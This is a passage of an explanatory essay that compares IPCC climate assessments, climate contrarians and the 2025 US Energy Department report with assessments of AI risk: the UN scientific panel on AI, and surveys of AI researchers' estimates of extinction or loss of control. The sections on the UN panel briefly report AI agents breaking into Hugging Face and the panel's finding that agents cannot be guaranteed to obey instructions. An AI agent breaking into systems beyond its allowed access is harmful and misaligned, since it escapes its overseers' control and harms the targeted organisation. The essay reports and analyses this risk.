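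### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), the panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. The AI panel consists of 40 experts, whereas the IPCC is a panel of governments that appoints scientists to write for it.

Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington writes that the panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and serve three-year terms that began in February 2026. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against them, while China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favour. Bengio co-chairs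 the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, about four months after it first met. Its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement on non-military AI, without recommending policies. The report represents a "broad consensus" of the members, but "no member is expected to endorse every single point". The members jointly found that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) will obey instructions, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. They also list questions they could not answer with confidence, such as how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic.

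In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The panel concluded that stopping this incident "is no assurance" that people can reliably control AI agents, as reported in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). But the panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, according to the web page for its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The 2021 sea-level passage also described a serious outcome without putting a number on it.

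Critics soon disputed the panel's account of the cause. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. The panel did note that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it called the way companies train agents the more serious concern. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) raised a related objection to the July report, whose agreed definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. Both criticisms concern responsibility more than danger, so a person could accept either one and still expect future agents to be hard to control.

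The panel's independence is also disputed. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. The panel's own report names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and states that members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Even if members keep that promise, a financial tie could still influence which questions they study.

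The two AI assessments are less independent than they may appear. Bengio leads both. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf advised on the 2026 safety report and sit on the UN panel, and Hoda Heidari and Balaraman Ravindran contributed to the 2025 edition before joining the panel. The UN panel also cites the safety report repeatedly. Agreement between the two should therefore count for less than agreement between separate groups that had each examined the evidence for themselves.

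### How the three compare

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence available | Long records of measurements, well-tested physics and many climate models | Laboratory tests, some real incidents, and forecasts | Similar evidence, plus company disclosures and an outside investigation of the 2026 incident |
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | Government nominees comment and the writers decide | Governments appoint the members but do not approve the findings |
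| Independence from industry | Authors assess mostly public research, and industry experts can take part | Independent writers, with AI companies among the reviewers | Members serve in a personal capacity, some come from companies, and critics question ties to donors |
| Joint judgment or range | Joint judgments with stated confidence, and ranges for quantities | A joint judgment on current systems and a range of views on future loss of control | Joint judgments on current safeguards and no probability for loss of control |

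The most important difference is access to evidence. Anyone with the training can check temperature records, and research groups in many countries run their own climate models. AI companies hold much of the important information about their systems and, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out, largely design the safety tests they have to pass. Even an AI assessment with independent authors can therefore depend on what the industry chooses to disclose.

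Government approval is harder to judge. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a body needs both scientific credibility and political legitimacy, which can conflict. The IPCC gains legitimacy by giving governments a say over every line of the summary, but this makes its work slow and its language cautious. The UN panel could publish a brief within weeks of an incident because no government had to approve it, but this also means that no government has committed itself to the brief's contents.

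One intermediate proposal, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), would let an advisory council amend the UN panel's text by a two-thirds vote, with notes recording dissent. This would prevent one country from blocking a finding, but it would let a majority change a scientific statement for political reasons. A government on the losing side could also reject the result more easily than a text it had approved itself.

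### What an assessment can and cannot create

A good assessment creates a common position that anyone can cite. Since 2021, a minister who doubts that humans have warmed the planet has had to contradict a sentence that their own government approved. No one can hold governments to the AI reports in this way, but the reports do give them a shared starting point. A legislator can cite the 2026 safety report as evidence that experts take loss of control seriously, but not as evidence that experts expect it or have dismissed it.

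An assessment can't create agreement that the evidence does not support. The IPCC gave no best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2013 because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. If the UN's AI panel had to publish one probability of AI catastrophe, its members could average their guesses or settle on a phrase vague enough for everyone to accept. Either would look like a consensus, so a government couldn't tell whether the members had agreed.

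Experts who disagree can make progress by finding out which assumption divides them. The UN panel's chapter on the economy describes an exercise in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated how AI would affect growth. Most of the economists' disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, so they mainly disagreed about how the economy would absorb AI. Researchers can start to study that now.

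## Disagreement inside climate science, and the contrarian minority

Climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming can still differ by a factor of two about how much more warming to expect, or by a factor of twenty about the damage. A much smaller number of people reject the human cause, or accept some human influence but reject most of the field's conclusions about its size and danger. In political arguments, people often treat uncertainty about the amount of warming as doubt about its cause.

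### Climate sensitivity since 1979

In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The committee had results from two modelling groups, one showing about 2°C of warming and the other about 4°C. Syukuro Manabe, who led one of the groups, later recalled that Charney added half a degree at each end as a margin of error. This rough range lasted for four decades.

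| Year | Source | Range for a doubling | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney committee | 1.5–4.5°C | About 3°C |
| 1990 and 1995 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2–4.5°C | About 3°C |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The last three rows give ranges that the IPCC's authors rated "likely".

Scientists agree closely on the direct effect of carbon dioxide, which is about 1.2°C of warming per doubling of its atmospheric concentration. They disagree about feedbacks, the further changes that warming sets off. Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds may change in ways that add to the warming or reduce it, and they account for most of the uncertainty.

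If feedbacks add a fraction f of the total warming, then total = 1.2 + f × total, which gives total = 1.2 ÷ (1 − f). The planet warms by 2.4°C if f is 0.5, by 3.0°C if f is 0.6, and by 4.0°C if f is 0.7. Each equal step in f adds more warming than the one before, so even modest disagreement about clouds greatly widens the range of worst-case estimates, which is why high values were so hard to rule out.

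In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity by combining studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the 19th century and evidence from ancient climates. They put the sensitivity between 2.6 and 3.9°C, with 66% probability. The IPCC used a similar approach in its 2021 report.

Some published estimates are still lower. In 2018 Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, and Judith Curry, a climatologist then retired from Georgia Tech, calculated best estimates of about 1.5 to 1.7°C from the warming observed so far. Most specialists think this method's estimates are too low. Parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed slowly, which has helped preserve low clouds that reflect sunlight. Specialists expect some of that cloud cover to disappear when those waters catch up, and later measurements can test whether it does.

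### What IPCC authors expect by 2100

The IPCC doesn't assign probabilities to its emission scenarios, so its reports contain no forecast of how hot the century will actually get. In 2024 the Guardian asked all 843 people who had served as IPCC lead authors or review editors since 2018 for their own forecasts, and 380 (45%) replied (Table.Media, *Survey*, 2024). Almost 80% of respondents expected at least 2.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100, and almost half expected at least 3°C (Carrington, 2024). Only 6% thought the world would keep to the 1.5°C limit.

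Part of this spread comes from judgments about politics rather than physics. A respondent who expected 2°C and one who expected 3.5°C may have agreed about climate sensitivity but disagreed about how fast governments would cut emissions, a subject on which an expert on clouds has no special knowledge. The most worried authors may also have been the most willing to answer a newspaper.

Wynes, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, found similar pessimism about temperature in a separate survey of 211 IPCC authors. Most respondents doubted the world would stay well below 2°C, but they were more hopeful that carbon dioxide emissions would reach net zero in the second half of the century. Their estimates of what their peers believed correlated strongly with their own views, so those with extreme expectations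 thought they were closer to the average than they were. An individual expert may therefore be a poor guide to what the rest of the field thinks.

### Estimates of the damage

Experts disagree even more about how much harm warming will do. For a study published in 1994, the economist William Nordhaus asked 19 experts how warming would affect the world economy. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists and five were natural scientists or engineers.

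For 3°C of warming by 2090, their best guesses ranged from no loss to a loss of 21% of world output, with a median of 1.9% and a mean of 3.6%. For 6°C by the same date, they ranged from 0.8% to 62%, with a median of 5.5% and a mean of 10.4%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than the mainstream economists'.

The economists reasoned that most of a modern economy takes place indoors or can move and adapt. The natural scientists worried more about ecosystems and abrupt changes, which have no market prices. Since nobody had observed a world 3°C warmer, neither group could settle the matter with data. In 2019 the economist Robert Pindyck published a much larger survey, in which climate scientists again expected more damage than economists did.

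Nordhaus also asked for the probability of a catastrophe, which he defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world income. For the 3°C scenario, the median answer was 0.5% and the mean was 4.8%. AI researchers' answers about extinction are skewed in the same way, with a mean well above the median. Extinction is far more severe than the loss Nordhaus described, and he surveyed only 19 people, whom he picked himself. But his question is a closer climate counterpart to the AI surveys than the 97% figure is, and climate experts look divided on it too.

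In 2009, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues asked 43 scientists about five possible tipping points, large and hard-to-reverse changes that warming could trigger: a breakdown of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest and a lasting shift in El Niño. Each expert gave a lowest and a highest probability, such as 10% and 50%, instead of a single number. A wider range meant that the expert was less certain.

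Many of the intervals were wide. Even so, by combining the answers cautiously, the team calculated that the chance of triggering at least one of the five was at least 16% if the planet warmed by 2 to 4°C above its temperature in 2000, and at least 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C. Many of the experts' upper figures would imply far higher chances. A divided group can still produce a useful estimate, because someone deciding whether to take the risk seriously may need only the lower bound.

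### Who the contrarians are

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who reject the mainstream findings, because the number depends on who qualifies. The best-known list is the Oregon Petition, which began circulating in 1998 and eventually gathered 31,487 American signatures. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific field could sign, including doctors and engineers. The organisers listed 9,029 signatories with doctorates and 39 who specialised in climatology. Skeptical Science estimates that the signatories make up about 0.3% of Americans with science degrees.

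The petition came with a letter from Frederick Seitz, the physicist who had accused the IPCC of deception two years earlier, and an article formatted to look like a paper from the National Academy of Sciences' journal. Seitz was a former president of the academy, which publicly dissociated itself from the petition. In 2001 *Scientific American* sampled 30 signatories who claimed doctorates in climate-related fields and identified 26. Of those, eleven still agreed with the petition, and only one of the eleven was an active climate researcher. Six said they would no longer sign, and three did not remember the petition.

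The petition's signatories declared that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases would cause "catastrophic heating". A scientist who accepted that humans caused most of the warming could still have signed, so the petition cannot measure dissent about attribution, even among signatories qualified to judge it.

Contrarians are a small minority among researchers, and they tend to have published less on climate. In the comparison of signatories by Anderegg and colleagues, about 80% of the unconvinced group had published fewer than 20 climate papers, compared with less than 10% of the convinced group. A few contrarians have published extensively. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville built one of the main satellite records of air temperature. In the 1990s it showed almost no warming of the lower atmosphere and became a leading argument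 against the climate models. Other researchers then found that the calculations had neglected the satellites' loss of altitude and, in 2005, that an adjustment for the time of day had the wrong sign. Christy and Spencer accepted these corrections, and their record now shows clear warming, although less than some others.

### What happened when researchers reran contrarian papers

Some contrarian scientists attribute the warming to causes such as changes in the sun, natural ocean cycles and heat from cities near weather stations. Others accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argue that models exaggerate the effect, or that the benefits to plants outweigh the harm.

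In 2016 Rasmus Benestad, a climatologist at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, and six colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 38 contrarian papers and published their computer code. They found recurring mistakes, such as unsuitable statistics, missing physics and the omission of data that did not fit. One of the papers explained about 4,000 years of Greenland temperatures by cycles linked to the moon and the sun. Its model failed when Benestad's team applied it to the earlier part of the ice-core record, which the paper had left out. A model with enough adjustable cycles can match almost any curve, so the fit to the chosen period was weak evidence.

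The team also noticed that the papers contradicted one another about what was causing the warming, whereas separate lines of evidence in mainstream science point to the same cause. However, the team picked well-known papers that it already considered wrong and did not examine a matching set of mainstream papers in the same way, so the study can't show how much more often contrarian papers contain errors. Its findings about individual errors are easier to trust, since anyone can run the code.

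### Visibility and money

Contrarians are far more visible in the media than their research would suggest. Alexander Petersen and two colleagues (2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists, using about 200,000 research papers and 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles than the scientists. In selected mainstream outlets the difference was only 1%, so most of the excess came from newer and more partisan websites.

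The 49% figure partly reflects how the team made its lists. It chose the scientists for their citations and the contrarians, many of whom were not scientists, for their public prominence, so the contrarians were already likely to appear in the news. The near-equal coverage in mainstream outlets is more telling, because opinion in the field is far from evenly split.

Some of the visibility came from organised effort. The sociologist Robert Brulle identified 91 American organisations that opposed action on climate change and found that their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Most of them also worked on other subjects, so an unknown share of the money went to climate campaigns. In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed that scientists at the oil company Exxon had forecast warming accurately from the late 1970s onwards, while the company publicly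 stressed the uncertainty. Such funding helps to explain why doubts that specialists had answered kept returning to public debate. It does not show that any particular argument is wrong, because that requires checking the argument itself, as Benestad's team did.

### The 2025 Department of Energy report

In 2025 the US government gave dissenting scientists an official platform when Energy Secretary Chris Wright recruited Christy, Spencer, Curry, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick to form a Climate Working Group. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's regular review of climate change, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). In *The new DOE climate report* (2025), the physicist Ken Rice wrote that someone asking ten years earlier who might write a contrarian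 report would have heard many of the same names.

The group published its 141-page report on 29 July 2025. The Department of Energy (2025) lists its main conclusions:

- Warming from carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good.
- US historical data do not support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense.
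- US policies will have effects on the global climate that are too small to detect, and only after long delays.

The authors also stressed that carbon dioxide helps plants grow. Most of these claims concern how much warming there is, how harmful it is and how to respond to it. In a foreword quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Wright called climate change "real" but said energy poverty was a greater threat. The authors came closer to disputing attribution when they argued that scientists might have underestimated the sun's role in late 20th-century warming.

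More than 85 scientists responded within the department's 30-day comment period. *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) runs to over 400 pages. In its summary, Dessler and Kopp accuse the five of misrepresenting research and selecting convenient data. They also calculated that nearly 11% of the citations in the department's report were to its authors' own work, against an average of 2.4% in the IPCC's 2021 volume on physical science. A team of five will cite itself more than a team of hundreds, but in two chapters of the department's report the share was above a quarter.

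One dispute was over whether sea level rise is accelerating. The five wrote that US tide gauges taken together showed "no obvious acceleration". Dessler and Kopp replied that the report contains no statistical test of this, and that tests do find acceleration, both at many single gauges and in the combined record. In *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025), Curry cited a newer paper in which about 95% of suitable locations showed no significant acceleration.

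That paper does not answer the objection, because the original claim was about the average across gauges. Winds and currents move the water at a single gauge up and down by far more than a year's rise, so a real acceleration can easily go undetected there. Averaging 100 gauges with unrelated fluctuations would cut the noise to a tenth. Real gauges often fluctuate together, so averaging reduces the noise less, but a trend can still be clear in the average and invisible at most individual sites.

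The report pointed out that climate models had overestimated warming in the US Corn Belt. Dessler and Kopp object that the region covers less than 1% of the planet and has had unusual changes in land use, and that across the Northern Hemisphere the models are about as likely to underestimate warming as to overestimate it. Curry answers that the Corn Belt matters economically. The error there is a fair reason for a farmer to distrust local forecasts, but little reason to think that the models exaggerate global warming.

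The reply had weaknesses too. Dessler and Kopp concede that they must have made errors in the time available. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist whom Curry quotes, judged the department's report "pretty strong" and the reply "pretty weak" on emission scenarios and extreme weather. He expected the balance to differ on other topics. He objected in particular to the reply's statement that changes may be occurring even where the records show no significant trend. This is statistically correct, because a weak test can miss a real change, but it is not evidence that a change has occurred.

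The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, carried out their own review. They received responses to their request for information from more than 200 people and organisations, along with over 600 peer-reviewed articles, according to E&E News' *National Academies clap back at Trump team on climate*. *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) concluded that the government's 2009 finding of harm was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. The National Academies (2025) news release described the evidence of harm as beyond scientific dispute. Agreement that harm exists is compatible with the large differences over its size that Nordhaus found.

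### Whether consensus suppresses inquiry

Curry objects more broadly to how the field treats dissent. She argues that scientists can weigh the same evidence differently and reach different conclusions, and that "consensus enforcement" has hidden this from policymakers, who need to know it. She divides participants into those who insist that they are right and those who try to get it right. When the American Meteorological Society listed five basic flaws in the department's report, Curry replied that one should expect editorial bias when a society that takes such positions also publishes leading climate journals. If she is right, counting published papers would understate dissent.

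Some evidence supports the charge. In 2004 Phil Jones, a British climatologist and IPCC author, wrote in a private email that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if they had to "redefine what the peer-review literature is". McKitrick co-wrote one of them. When the email became public in 2009, it looked like proof that the field silenced its critics.

But the IPCC's 2007 report did discuss McKitrick's paper, and rejected its conclusion. Lewis and Curry's low estimate of climate sensitivity appeared in the American Meteorological Society's *Journal of Climate*. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature records and set up a project to recalculate them, partly funded by a foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch. In 2012 Muller announced that the records were sound and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. Dessler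 and Kopp acknowledge that the five authors had published some of their ideas in peer-reviewed journals, and say that other scientists examined and rejected those ideas.

Dissenters could get funding, publish and reach the IPCC's authors. This can't show how many young researchers avoided an unpopular question, and Curry may be right that some did. It is harder to see how suppression could explain the physical evidence, which Muller came to accept after starting out doubtful.

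The department's procedure did little to correct any such bias. The American Meteorological Society argued that a credible assessment needs authors with the full range of defensible views. Curry took this as support for the report, but its five authors all came from one end of that range. They spent four months on work that usually takes hundreds of experts several years, according to The Japan Times (2025). The department told Inside Climate News that its own scientists had reviewed the text (*Dozens of Scientists Call DOE Climate Report 'Fundamentally Incorrect'*). In a released Department of Energy email, Koonin suggested publishing the version those reviewers had seen, but worried that it might reveal "too much of how the sausage was made".

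### What became of the report

The report mattered because of the endangerment finding, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The law requires the agency to regulate a pollutant once it has made such a finding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). The EPA proposed to withdraw the finding on the day the report came out. Its main argument was legal, but it added an alternative scientific argument that relied heavily on a draft by the five, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

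Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025, arguing that the working group broke a law requiring federal advisory committees to be balanced and to work in the open. The department dissolved the group and claimed that this made the case moot. On 30 January 2026, Judge William Young ruled that the law had applied to the group (Bloomberg Government, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). By then the government had disclosed the group's records, and the judge considered the harm from withholding them remedied (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). He did not decide whether the group's science was right.

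Two weeks later the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding anyway, along with its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. In the final rule, EPA (2026) cited commenters' concerns about the working group's report and said it was not relying on the report "for any aspect of this final action". The agency argued instead that Congress had never given it the power to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change. Waldman (2026) concluded in *Trump sidelines climate contrarians in science rollback* that the administration did not want to risk a court battle over climate science.

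The EPA also argued that the limits were futile. It calculated that eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would lower the global temperature in 2100 by only about 0.037°C. The agency assumed for this calculation that the climate models were valid, although the five had spent much of their report criticising such models.

Five dissenters were enough to supply a scientific case for the proposed repeal, but the administration completed the repeal without one. States, cities and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in a federal appeals court. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case. They argued in their motion, quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, that the EPA had replaced its futility analysis, which originally rested on the five dissenters' draft, with one the public had not seen. As *D.C. Circuit Endangerment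 Finding Litigation* (2026) complained on the contrarian website Watts Up With That?, the court had still not set a timetable for arguments on the substance in mid-August.

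## What surveys of AI researchers show about catastrophe

William Nordhaus asked just 19 experts for the chance of a climate catastrophe. Survey teams have since asked thousands of researchers similar questions about AI. The typical respondent gives disaster a small but not negligible chance, and a large minority puts it at 10% or more. Critics question how reliable these estimates are, because most of the people invited did not reply and there is no established method for making them.

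### Four ways of asking about extinction

The largest set of probabilities still comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which ran from 5 to 24 October 2023 and drew replies from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. The team used four questions about the worst outcomes. In one, they asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also received one of the other three questions, chosen at random, about AI causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

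| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

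Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the question about it should have produced lower probabilities than the question about AI advances in general. Instead, its median was twice as high, at 10% rather than 5%. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% differed much less, at 51% for loss of control and 47% for AI advances in general. That small difference was enough to double the median because people tend to answer in round numbers. Different people answered the two questions, and with groups of this size a gap of four percentage points could be chance.

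The mean depended more on how the question was asked. Respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a mean probability of 16.2% when the team asked about AI advances directly, but gave an extremely bad impact a mean of 9% when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes. Having to leave some probability for the other four outcomes probably lowered the highest answers.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question. These effects were much larger in the survey's forecasts of timing than in its answers about extinction, at least across the four wordings of the extinction question that the team tried. Respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the team asked about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.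 Respondents who named a year for a given probability also expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34.

Many respondents thought both very good and very bad outcomes were possible, so dividing the field into "doomers" and "optimists" would misclassify many researchers. Although 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, almost half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. In a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, described by O'Donovan's team at University College London, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

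In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5%. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, even though the expected arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two answered much like the others, so the new sample probably does not explain the fall. A 2019 survey with 524 respondents, about 20% of those invited, had a median of 2% for the same category.

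In June 2026, Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results of a further wave from 2024 as "coming soon". The published answers are so far a poor guide to what researchers think now, because they date from less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT and long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Naming one greatest worry

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided probabilities. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, they invited 99,516 authors who had posted papers online in four AI-related areas of computer science, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study AI. They offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited.

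One survey question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of the answers. The most common category was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%).

The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, although both overlap with loss of control as AI safety researchers understand it. Adding them would bring the total to 8.4% at most. "Malicious use" could also include answers from people thinking of an engineered pandemic, which would be a catastrophe by most definitions. But broader categories would also raise the totals for other worries, and malicious use and misuse together already account for about 20%. Under any grouping,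 only a minority named extinction or loss of control first.

This is compatible with a median of 5%, since neither statistic can be worked out from the other. A group of 100 researchers could all give extinction a 5% chance but name false information as their greatest worry, because they think AI will almost certainly flood the internet with it. The median probability of extinction would then be 5%, and the share naming extinction first would be zero. If instead four of the 100 named extinction first and the other 96 considered it impossible, the share would be 4% and the median zero.

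The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues contains a similar ranking, based on asking 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73%. So researchers who rarely name extinction as their first worry may still be very concerned about catastrophic misuse.

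Some of these differences correlate with opinions about AGI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry for 10% of the sceptics and 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable.

The team draws a strong conclusion from the 3%, calling it a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. The figure is fair evidence against any claim that most AI researchers worry about extinction above all, but it is weak evidence of how probable they think extinction is. In the Responsible AI UK article, the team itself says the answers are valuable for showing how researchers currently perceive risk, rather than for prediction.

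### Newer forecasts from smaller groups

Much more recent probabilities come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that answers new questions in repeated waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the wave of 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, answering separately for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

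| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For the later dates, the estimated risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slower progress, and for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high. Someone who accepts both 2100 estimates and thinks the two scenarios are equally likely would put the overall risk at 6%. With the same estimates, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would put it at 2.8%. People who agree on the risk in each scenario can therefore differ by about a factor of two on the overall risk because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

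The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians without the spread around them, so readers cannot tell from the figures how far the experts disagreed. The experts' written reasons show some of the disagreement. Both optimists and pessimists thought that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the 10% threshold, because some expected earlier, smaller disasters to force governments to act.

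These results are not directly comparable to the 5% from 2023 because the outcomes differ. The panel's definition includes a pandemic that killed 15% of humanity, which would not be extinction. It excludes permanent rule by machines that killed nobody, which the 2023 survey would count. The 2023 question closest in time to the panel's asked about the next 100 years, and its median of 5% falls between the panel's two figures for 2100.

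Forecasters give much higher probabilities to smaller disasters, and a person could be almost sure of one while still considering human extinction far-fetched. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%. Both groups most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

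In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. The experts judged that, if current practices continued, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The panel's figure of 1% by 2030 was for a much larger catastrophe. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the panel's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. The experts were also a different group, which included risk managers at large companies, policymakers and staff of government AI safety institutes, as well as university researchers.

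Estimates vary with the group surveyed, and the difference is largest for people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 participants in a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 5% when the 2023 survey asked about nearly the same outcome over the next 100 years.

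The leaders may know the arguments better than the average AI researcher. But they chose their careers and received their invitations largely because they take the danger seriously, and the 59 include only those who agreed to share their answers publicly. Using them to represent AI researchers would exaggerate concern, much as estimating climate scientists' opinions from people who had signed sceptical petitions would exaggerate doubt.

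### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them approached AI from the standpoint of existential risk, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in the survey.

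The objection about the assumption applies only to the question on overall impact. The three direct questions about extinction did not include that assumption, and their medians were no lower, so it cannot explain the 5%. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to dismiss, because all four questions mentioned extinction, and asking people for its probability may make it seem more plausible to them. When O'Donovan's team asked people about their worries without suggesting any, few mentioned extinction.

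O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and reveals very little about the diversity or uncertainty of their views. The 2023 answers do show diverse views, from people who gave extinction no chance to people who thought it likely, but they don't show how uncertain each person was. One researcher may say 5% after years of thought, and another because it sounds suitably small. Kriegler's team avoided this problem with climate tipping points by letting each expert give a lowest and a highest probability, and AI surveys could do the same.

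An open-ended question also affects the answers, though. Because people were asked for only one worry, the survey missed the worries they ranked second. Extinction would have scored zero if all 3,718 people had ranked it second.

Grace defends asking for guesses even though they are probably unreliable. The answers disprove the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. Policymakers also have to base decisions on some view of the future, even if it is unstated. These arguments justify using the survey as a reason to investigate the danger, but not putting 5% into a cost-benefit calculation as though someone had measured it. Grace advises treating the numbers as rough estimates.

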